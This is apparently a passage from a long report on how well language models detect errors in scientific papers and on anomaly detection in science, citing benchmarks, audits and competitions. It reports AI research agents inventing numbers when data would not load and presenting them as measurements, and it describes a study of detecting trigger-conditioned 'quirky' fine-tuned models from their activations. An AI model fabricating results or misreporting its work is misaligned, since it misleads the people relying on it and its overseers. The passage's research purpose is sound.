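After reading the errors, Son and colleagues sorted them into six types and also compared the models by type. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated or manipulated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the image errors and less than 5% of the mathematical ones. Both types of error are notorious, so novelty probably doesn't explain either failure. The models that reasoned best about equations seem simply to have been poor at comparing pictures. Misused statistics, mislabelled materials and faulty experimental setups were the three rarest types, with nine errors in total, too few to show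 whether unusual errors are harder to find.

In the study's most relevant evidence, experts in mathematics and materials science read some of the models' output and found that the models struggled with specialised knowledge that was probably absent from the web. The models also failed to follow calculations when a paper skipped steps, and they overlooked conventions that everyone in the field follows, as a student might. A critic can't tell that a paper breaks a convention if the critic has never learned it. These were only a few cases, though, and the models are now old.

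### Errors that models planted

Authors admit few errors in public, so SPOT is small. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) built a much larger set by having Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 insert errors into papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The models altered passages to invalidate one of each paper's main claims. After trivial changes were filtered out, 713 altered papers remained.

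Five models then searched these papers and ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT 5 did best, ranking the planted error among its first three passages in 19.2% of the papers and among its first ten in 39.1%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 15.7% and 19.8%.

The researchers gave the models that planted errors no list of error types, and they present this as an advantage over benchmarks that test a dozen or so fixed types. This allows more variety, but the errors are still limited to the kinds those models can generate.

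Unfamiliarity with the errors is also an unlikely explanation for the low scores. Gemini planted 448 of the 713 errors (63%), so it had presumably encountered errors of these kinds, yet it still finished last when the critics could name ten passages. Planting an error is much easier than finding one, because the planter chooses which claim to change, while the critic has to locate the changed passage in a long technical paper.

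The models of 2025 missed most errors of familiar kinds, so neither benchmark gives much reason to think that they failed because the errors were of new kinds.

### Near-perfect scores on fixed lists

Newer models do far better on some tests. In a 2008 experiment, 607 human reviewers assessed three clinical trial papers without knowing that they contained planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same sort of test to 15 language models. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers had found 27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest.

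The models could have read about the 2008 papers, so Rust's team added a second set, made from trials published in 2026. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in this set, which memory of the old answers can't explain. But Gomenyuk (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that the second set contained the same 14 types of error as the first. Two other Anthropic models marked the reviews against a fixed answer key.

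The errors came from a well-known checklist. Textbooks on clinical trials explain at length how the allocation of patients can go wrong. These kinds of error are at most at level 3 on the novelty scale, and at level 1 for any model whose later training included practice in appraising trials. A model that noticed a fifteenth type of error would have received no credit for it. The scores also measure only recall, so they don't show how many false alarms the models raised.

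Results in economics are similar. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew up a codebook of the errors that occur in evaluations of public policy and tested how well models detect them. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of errors in papers that contained only one. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year. The researchers measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the rate of false alarms for Codex 5.6 Sol is unknown.

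A third study from 2026, Hamroun's *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, reports much less favorable results. Hamroun asked four current models to review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Hamroun then planted one flaw in each manuscript's methods or statistics, chosen to suit its field. The weakest model detected 17.0% of these flaws and the best 60.5%.

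| Test | Source of the errors | Best critic | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Natural, admitted by authors | o3 | 21.1% |
| Xi, Rao and colleagues | Planted by models, with no list of types | GPT 5 | 39.1%, in ten guesses |
| Geekweek Interia, on Rust's study | Planted, 14 fixed types | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Types from a codebook | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |
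| Hamroun | Planted, one per article, specific to the field | Best of four | 60.5% |

In the table, critics did better on the tests where someone had listed the errors in advance, but those tests also used newer models than the first two did. The lists, the newer models, or both may explain the better results. Running Opus 5.5 or Codex 5.6 Sol on SPOT would help to separate the two explanations.

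Hamroun's models were current, so their age can't explain the errors they missed, but the instructions might. Hamroun asked for a full review with a recommendation, and a model that has to comment on everything may search less thoroughly for faults. Xi, Rao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 13 flawed papers in which GPT-4 did badly when asked to review a paper but better when asked to find errors. The specialised flaws may also have been harder to find. Since Hamroun's study changed both the instructions and the errors, it can't show how much either mattered.

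Those models were willing to criticise. Of the 800 reviews of unaltered articles, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for every article and another for only 17.5% of them. Reviewers often ask for improvements to sound work, so a demand for revision isn't quite a false alarm. But if a model recommends major revision or rejection for every article, its recommendations can't help an editor decide which ones are flawed.

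### Checking the flags by hand

To learn what a critic would find in the existing literature, someone has to run it on ordinary papers, rather than papers with planted errors, and check what it reports.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading venues for AI research. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second copy removed those it judged to be false alarms. The researchers told both copies to consider only objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and contradictions, and to ignore matters of judgement, such as the choice of experiments. The system reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper.

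The researchers examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the human checkers thought 86 could change a result or mislead a reader. To estimate recall, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that its members had co-written. The AI checker found 60% of the planted mistakes.

These findings cast some doubt on the precision reported for SPOT. o3's recall and precision imply that it raised about 315 flags on the 83 papers, nearly four per paper. Son and colleagues counted almost 300 as false because they matched no error that the authors had admitted. Based on expert case studies, they considered such flags highly unlikely to be genuine errors. Yet Bianchi and colleagues confirmed more than four mistakes per paper, while SPOT lists about one. The comparison is rough because Bianchi and colleagues'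 60 papers were all ones in which the checker had reported something serious, and GPT-5 is a better critic than o3. Still, some of o3's "false" flags were probably real mistakes that nobody had admitted.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the flags were counterexamples to theorems with published proofs. Five out of five is encouraging, but the sample is small, because a critic whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in twenty tries. Castillo-Ramirez also notes that nobody knows what the AI missed in the other papers.

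A larger search appears in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), where the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports on an AI search for counterexamples in papers from the preprint server arXiv. The results were:

| Outcome | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Statement fails as written, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
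| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Many colleagues have told Gehrunger that they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could well explain the improvement, though the fall in major errors is uncertain because the last figure in the table represents just two papers. If AI checking is the explanation, the literature is also becoming a harder test for models, because the errors that remain in new papers will increasingly be the ones that models miss.

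### The 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026 Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly a thousand major errors in astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. The project's website lists 872. Handmer said the audit had indexed about 150,000 papers and checked 50,000 of them.

Durrett (2026) first objected, in *In defense of astrophysics*, that the audit seemed larger than it was. It checked most of the 50,000 papers only for problems such as copied text, traces of chatbot output, retractions and leftover notes to self, and found very little. It examined the arguments of only 659 papers, beginning with the 200 most cited. All 872 errors came from those 659 papers, an average of 1.3 per paper.

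Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at some errors in papers Torrey knew. The first on the list concerns a 2015 paper on how the share of heavy elements in galaxies depends on their mass. Astronomers estimate that share from a galaxy's light, using one of several conversion formulas, or calibrations, which give different answers. The paper reports that its simulations agree with observations, but according to the audit, they agree only if one mixes calibrations for galaxies at different distances.

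Torrey thought the paper's claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. He also found the audit's proposed correction barely readable. The correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each calibration has known uncertainties. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, as he is an author of work that disputes the same claim.

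Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's errors and that the audit has taken up people's time in correcting them. That is probably true of the examples Torrey examined, but he looked at only a few papers that he happened to know, so his examples don't show what fraction of the whole list is correct. Checking a random 100 of the 872 would give a much better estimate.

The contrast with mathematics isn't surprising, because a lemma states exactly what it claims and one exception refutes it. If a critic shows why a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, as Castillo-Ramirez notes. The claim "Our simulations agree with observations" has no such exact meaning. Astrophysicists learn from one another how close the agreement must be and which calibrations are acceptable, and they seldom write this down. A critic without that knowledge can reason carefully from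 a standard that nobody in the field uses. The experts who studied SPOT described the same weakness a year and a half earlier.

### How new were the confirmed errors?

Bianchi and colleagues sorted the mistakes into four categories: mathematics and formulas (54.0%), text (31.4%), tables and figures (9.3%) and cross-references (5.3%). Recall on the planted mistakes was highest for mathematics, at 66.7%, and lowest for cross-references, at 53.8%. But these categories are based on where in the paper a mistake occurs. A mistyped exponent and an invalid proof both count as mathematics, although they break different rules. So we can't tell from the totals whether any of the 263 confirmed mistakes was of a new kind without looking at individual cases.

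In one case, a paper on word meanings stated that a public dataset contained 30 million pairs and that the authors had trained on the first 15 million. The dataset has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the true size must have come from its training data. Misstated quantities are among the most familiar kinds of error. The case also shows how much a critic's success can depend on whether its training data included the relevant fact. If the dataset had appeared after GPT-5's training cutoff, the checker would have had no way to detect the error.

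Another paper describes a method for turning a network of points and arrows into a code. The authors claimed that two different networks can never get the same code. Their method collects the numbers attached to certain end points and gives each distinct collection its own code. In the proof, they assumed that two networks had the same code and concluded that the networks had the same end points. The checker objected that having the same code shows only that the collections of numbers are equal, and different end points can have the same numbers.

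The checker could have found this error by working out what the premise implies, and it identifies the exact step that fails, which is good evidence that it derived the critique. But mathematics courses often warn students against assuming that two things are identical because they share a description, so this kind of error is an old one and belongs at level 3 at most.

Castillo-Ramirez gives a third case, from his own work. He had long wondered about a subtle calculation in a paper he published in 2023 and asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check it. According to its output, the proof of one theorem misdescribed certain mathematical objects, but the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. His co-author had told him of the same problem a few months earlier. If the two had told no one else, as seems likely, the training data contained no report of this error. But a proof that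 misdescribes the objects it is about is not a new kind of error.

None of these finds has been shown to be above level 3, and even level 3 is hard to establish because the models' developers don't publish what the later training contained.

The searches for counterexamples are the most likely place to find something at level 4. A counterexample shows that a statement is false whatever mistake led the author to believe it, so the critic doesn't need to have seen that mistake before, or even to identify it. Some of the false statements in Gehrunger's 656 papers may rest on a mistake that no textbook describes. To find out, a mathematician would have to find the step where each proof went wrong and check whether anyone had described that kind of mistake before. Gehrunger classified the errors by severity, which doesn't answer this question.

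None of these cases tested Level 5, because someone had settled the standard before the critic began. Bianchi's checker had instructions to flag only objective mistakes, the clinical study used a fixed key, and a counterexample refutes a statement that already has a definite meaning.

### Papers written by AI

AI-written papers might contain faults that human authors seldom commit, and models trained mostly on human work would have had little chance to learn to spot them. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a project called "Into the Unknown", in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers generated by AI agents and found integrity defects in 114 (84%). Only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review, and no paper met all the researchers' criteria.

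The study also drew attention to the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Suppose an agent can't load a data file, invents numbers so that its program will run, and later reports the output as a measurement. The resulting paper could be entirely consistent, with tables that add up and conclusions that follow from them. A critic that read only the paper would find no departure from any standard, however well it reasoned. If it also had the agent's program and log of actions, it might find the invented numbers in only a minute.

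Most of the tests in this section would miss such a fault because of how they were designed. Son and colleagues discarded errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, and the checkers of AI and mathematics papers worked only from the papers. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence of how well critics would handle AI-written research.

Whether these defects are new in kind depends on how we describe them. Judged by the result, reporting a measurement that nobody made is ordinary fabrication, which people committed long before there were language models. But a person who invents data generally knows it, whereas an agent may insert a placeholder at one stage and treat it as real at the next. If we describe the error by the steps that produced it, it could be at level 4, since few accounts of misconduct would mention anything similar. This second description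 is the useful one for a critic that has the log, because the critic has to look for those steps.

But a reviewing model can miss errors even when it has the log. Gemini had one when it let the padded orders pass, and a reviewing model may have the same gaps as the model that wrote the paper.

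## Detecting anomalies in scientific data

Scientists sometimes search for things that nobody has described, so they have no examples to train a detector on. Anomaly detection avoids this problem by modelling normal data and flagging whatever departs from it, whether or not the departure is an error. A critic that worked this way would need no examples of errors, so it wouldn't matter which kinds its training data lacked.

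### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each item x a score, which is higher the less x resembles normal data. One method is to estimate a probability density p from normal data, which is high where items are common and low where they are rare, and use

s(x) = −log p(x)

Suppose a scale's readings of a 100-gram weight form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 grams. If the anomaly score is the negative natural log of a reading's probability density, a reading of 100.1 grams scores 0.5 more than a reading of exactly 100, and a reading of 100.3 scores 4.5 more. Densities are hard to estimate for images, which consist of thousands of numbers, so many detectors instead measure the distance from an item to its nearest neighbours among normal items. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each item and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal data should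 reconstruct unusual items badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as the score.

To set the threshold, the user scores some normal items that the detector did not train on. With 1,000 such items and a tolerable false-alarm rate of 5%, the user puts the threshold just below the 50th highest score. This requires no anomalies, but measuring recall does. Developers may also use example anomalies to choose between versions of a detector. *MADGRAV* (2026) describes an autoencoder for detecting gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. Its developers kept the version that detected the most simulated signals.

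A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be useless in practice. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, records continuously at two sites. If software scores its data in windows of 50 milliseconds, there are about 630 million windows a year, and a 5% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm every second. To get down to one a year, astronomers rely on two detectors. If each wrongly flags one window in 25,000, independently of the other, both flag the same window about once in 625 million, or about once a year. *Template-free search for gravitational wave events using coincident anomaly detection* (2026) assumes this independence to estimate recall at one false alarm a year.

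Showing that false alarms are rare also takes a lot of normal data. In *A Practical Study of Lightweight Neural Gravitational-Wave Detection in Real LIGO Noise* (2025), three of four trained networks raised no false alarms in 22.7 days of data. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 48 a year, since a network with that rate would raise none in 22.7 days 5% of the time.

The score can mislead when the data have many dimensions. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which scores 51, while a typical mixed sequence scores about 67. A detector that flagged only high scores would miss the 100 heads. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by flagging a batch of data whose average score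 is too high or too low.

Researchers also have to obtain the normal data. Guo, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using normal to find abnormal* that training on clean recordings is circular, because researchers must already have found the anomalies to remove them. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by training their detector only on simulated noise, but the detector may then flag any harmless feature of real noise that the simulation leaves out.

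### The gap between unusual and wrong

An anomaly in LIGO's data may be a new type of astronomical event, a disturbance from an earthquake, or a rare but harmless fluctuation. An anomaly score can't distinguish these, because it measures how much an item differs from other items rather than from a standard.

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that anomalies appear only against a background of expectations. Someone who doesn't know what an experiment should produce can't notice when it produces something else. Physicists get many of their expectations from theory. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes a discovery in fundamental physics as a statistically significant departure from what the best current models predict.

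Expectations can hide anomalies too. Kuhn's main illustration was an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949). Participants saw playing cards for fractions of a second, including trick cards such as a red six of spades. They needed about four times as long, on average, to identify the trick cards as the ordinary ones. At first they usually reported a trick card as a normal one, without apparent doubt. Some saw a compromise, such as a purple six. After recognising one trick card, participants recognised others more quickly.

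The red six of spades was an anomaly, but whether it was an error depends on the standard used to judge it. It would be a misprint in a casino's deck, but it was correct in Bruner and Postman's experiment because they had ordered it that way.

In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) observed that researchers had published many systems that flag unusual network traffic as a possible attack, but few operators used them. They blamed this partly on a "semantic gap" between reporting that traffic is unusual and telling an operator what it means. A sudden large transfer at night, for example, could be theft or a newly scheduled backup. They also argued that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new, which anomaly detection requires.

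### Rare galaxies and interesting galaxies

A model that has read about a subject may be able to supply the missing judgement. In *Identifying Scientifically Interesting Galaxies with Vision-Language Models*, Cheng, Koblischke and Bovy (2026) tested this on 20,000 Hubble Space Telescope images, 167 of which showed known anomalies. They showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sixteen images at a time and asked it to select the scientifically interesting ones and rate them from 1 to 5. Each image appeared in ten random groups, so its total score could range from 0 to 50. The model received no example images.

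For comparison, the team used two older detectors, both working on features from a network trained to describe galaxy shapes. One measured the distance to an image's ten nearest neighbours. The other, an isolation forest, splits the data at random again and again and gives high scores to images that soon end up alone. The counts below follow from the published recall:

| Method | Anomalies in top 300 | Precision | Anomalies in about 2,000 | Precision |
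|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 83 (49.7%) | 28% | 164 (98.2%) | 7.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 30 (18.0%) | 10% | 142 (85.0%) | 7.1% |
| Isolation forest | 18 (10.8%) | 6% | 117 (70.1%) | 5.9% |

Gemini's last two figures are for 2,095 images and the others' are for 2,000, which makes little difference. Gemini's advantage is clearest near the top of the list, where an astronomer would start. Choosing images at random would give a precision of 0.8%.

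Anomalies are much rarer in a real survey than in this test set. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted the results to a rate of one anomaly per 1,200 images, precision at the same threshold fell from 7.8% to 0.84%. At that rate, the top 2,000 images would contain only 45.6% of the anomalies.

Instrument faults are a common problem for detectors that flag rare images, since a streak on an image is as unusual as a new type of galaxy. Only four of Gemini's 200 highest-ranked images mainly showed such an artefact. This is encouraging, but Cheng and colleagues did not count artefacts for the older detectors. They also favoured images without quality warnings when assembling the test set, which probably removed many artefacts.

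The 167 anomalies were already known. An earlier machine-learning system had searched 99.6 million images with guidance from people, and experts had inspected its 5,000 highest-scoring results. Anything that search missed couldn't count as an anomaly in the new test. The known anomalies include merging galaxies and gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it. Astronomers have written about both for decades, so Gemini's training data surely included descriptions of them. Gemini also gave the highest score to a known lens missing from the reference list, which shows it wasn't merely reproducing the earlier search, but that lens was also of a familiar type.

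Gemini rated the images better than the older detectors by drawing on what people have written about galaxies, so it depends more on past examples than they do. It might classify an object unlike anything in the literature as an uninteresting smudge. The nearest-neighbour method would give the same object a high score if its features were unusual, but the score would not indicate whether the object was worth studying.

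### Hidden butterflies and hidden signals

In *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science*, Campolongo, Chou and colleagues (2025) set up three public competitions that tested detectors on anomalies deliberately left out of their training data.

In the butterfly competition, entrants trained on images of several subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and on one type of hybrid between two of them. The hidden test added hybrids of other *H. erato* subspecies. It also included hybrids of a second species, *H. melpomene*, whose subspecies have evolved to look like those of the first. Zhao (2025), in *AnomalyHybrid*, measured the share of each group that a detector found when it wrongly flagged 5% of non-hybrids. The ranges cover three ways of fitting the detector:

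| Training data | Hybrid type seen in training | Unseen hybrids, same species | Hybrids of the lookalike species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 85–92% | 4–14% | 61–62% |
| With artificial hybrids added | 81–86% | 32–43% | 48–52% |

Detectors trained on the original images were little better at finding unseen hybrids of the same species than random flagging, which would find 5% of each group. Yet they found most hybrids of another species, which resembled the hybrid they had trained on. They had apparently learned the appearance of one hybrid rather than what makes a butterfly a hybrid. In *Anomaly Detection*, a presentation to entrants, Campolongo reported the same pattern for the organisers' baselines.

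Zhao made the artificial hybrids by combining the colours of one butterfly with the outlines of another. These are much like planted errors, and adding them roughly tripled the best result on unseen hybrids. The published percentages for unseen hybrids are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably contained only 28 of them, which would mean the best result rose from 4 to 12.

*Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering* (Ruan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) builds the definition of a hybrid into its detector. The team trained a model to identify subspecies and, for each known hybrid, to divide its probability equally between the two parents. A butterfly counts as a hybrid if no subspecies gets more than 75%. This rule should work for any pair of parents, and it is close to derivation because it relies on what a hybrid is. But it helps little if the model can't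 detect both parents in the wings. The team's score on what appear to be the unseen hybrids was the highest of six leading teams, but it was still only 0.21 out of 1, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 for the others. (The column is headed "non-hybrid", but its low values match the organisers' results for unseen hybrids.)

Entrants in the gravitational-wave competition received real background noise and two types of simulated signal: merging black holes, and a brief generic wave that stood in for unknown sources. The hidden data contained other variations. Yan, Leung and colleagues (2025) describe the winning entry in *DeepGrav*. They first tried an autoencoder trained on background noise, but it also reconstructed new background noise badly. So they trained an ordinary classifier to separate noise from the two supplied types of signal, and it scored 98.3% on the hidden data.

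Under the organisers' scoring rule, this means the classifier caught 98.3% of the hidden signals at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the background. With 50-millisecond windows, that is two false alarms a second. Although the competition was in anomaly detection, the winners relied on learning from examples. The 98.3% isn't broken down by signal type, so it doesn't show how well the classifier did on signals unlike the supplied ones.

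The third competition concerned floods at 12 ports on the US east coast. Entrants had to use satellite maps to predict the dates on which the sea would rise above a set level. They knew what kind of event to predict, so the results provide little evidence about whether models can detect new kinds of anomaly.

### Anomalies that show only in a crowd

SPARKER, the detector that Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues built, examines a whole batch of data for groups of items that are more common than they should be. It estimates

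f(x) = log [n(x | batch) / n(x | reference)]

where n is the density of items around x, first in the batch and then in a reference set free of anomalies. The function is positive where the batch has a surplus. SPARKER builds f from a few bell-shaped bumps, usually five, which move during training towards places where the two sets differ. To set the threshold, the researchers run the same procedure on 300 batches without anomalies and choose a level that only 5% of them exceed.

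SPARKER was tested on anomalies hidden in gravitational-wave recordings, particle collisions, butterfly images, photographs and text. It generally did as well as the other methods or better. When 1% of a batch of photographs showed striped textures, SPARKER flagged the batch 46% of the time, while methods that look for outlying items did so less than 20% of the time. It almost always flagged batches of lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* in which a language model had written 5% of the lines.

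The Dante test shows why looking at a batch can help. Many of the model's lines began with "E come quei che" ("and like those who"), a phrase Dante also used, so they were suspicious only because there were dozens of them. In the particle data, one bump responded to a surplus of collisions with a mass near that of the Higgs boson, the particle the researchers had hidden there. SPARKER had no knowledge of physics, so a physicist had to recognise what the mass meant.

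A batch method can only find an anomaly that recurs. The detector in *Template-free search* has a similar limit. It learns from events that appear at both LIGO sites, and a new type of event that occurred ten times a year would be too rare to learn from.

### Unusual activity inside a language model

Detectors can also look for anomalies in a language model's activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. The detectors learned what activations look like when a model answers easy questions correctly. They then scored how anomalous the activations were on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

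On arithmetic, the average AUC across detection methods was between 0.86 and 0.97, and the best methods were nearly perfect. Results on the other tasks were inconsistent. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49, no better than chance, for Llama. On judging the sentiment of a text, the average was near chance for both models. Llama had learned to use the faulty rule on both of these tasks, so there was an anomaly to detect. No method worked well across all the models and tasks, and methods that relied on activations tended to succeed and fail in the same cases.

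A faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors flagged those cases too. For the method that did best on Llama, the AUC was 0.81 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method gave the same answer, and 0.77 where they differed. The detector was responding to an unusual way of answering rather than to a wrong answer. A supervisor would want to know about both kinds of case, but a critic that reported an error each time would raise a false alarm whenever the answer was right.

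### Joining an alarm to a judgement

A critic could use an anomaly score to flag unfamiliar work, then judge separately whether the work is wrong. A language model already computes a probability p for each word it reads, so scoring code or prose by −log p takes little extra compute. When a passage scores high, the critic would work out which part of the standard applies to it and whether the passage complies. This separates noticing from judging, two steps that critics in earlier experiments often failed to connect.

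Suppose 10 of 10,000 functions contain an error of a new kind. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 6 of them, along with about 500 correct functions. A judge with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate then examines only the flagged functions and reports about 4 real errors and 50 false ones. Without the alarm, the same judge would report 7 real errors and 999 false ones. The alarm therefore raises precision from 0.7% to about 8%, but the judge misses 3 of the 7 errors it would otherwise have found. Precision would rise less if the unusual features that trigger the alarm also tended to cause the judge to make mistakes.

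Anomaly detection misses errors that look normal, and there may be many of them. The OpenBSD flaw was partly a missing check, and every remaining line of code could have been ordinary. The line `3045 * 0` in PrEx looked harmless because the symbol's meaning had changed. A critic should therefore use the alarm to decide where to look harder, and never to decide that work is sound.

SPARKER's approach might help where one model writes thousands of changes to a company's code. If the model keeps making the same new mistake, some pattern could appear more often than expected across the changes, even though each one looks normal. A new library might equally cause this, so someone would still have to read a few examples.

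An alarm could be most valuable at level 5, where there is no stated rule from which to derive an error, because it could prompt people to ask whether the standard is complete. But a detector can only respond to what it measures. One that recorded a processor's registers and memory would have found nothing unusual about a Spectre attack. One that recorded the timing of reads would have had the relevant data, but fast and slow reads are both normal. To find the leak, it would have had to compare runs with different secrets, and someone would first have had to suspect that the secret affected the timing.
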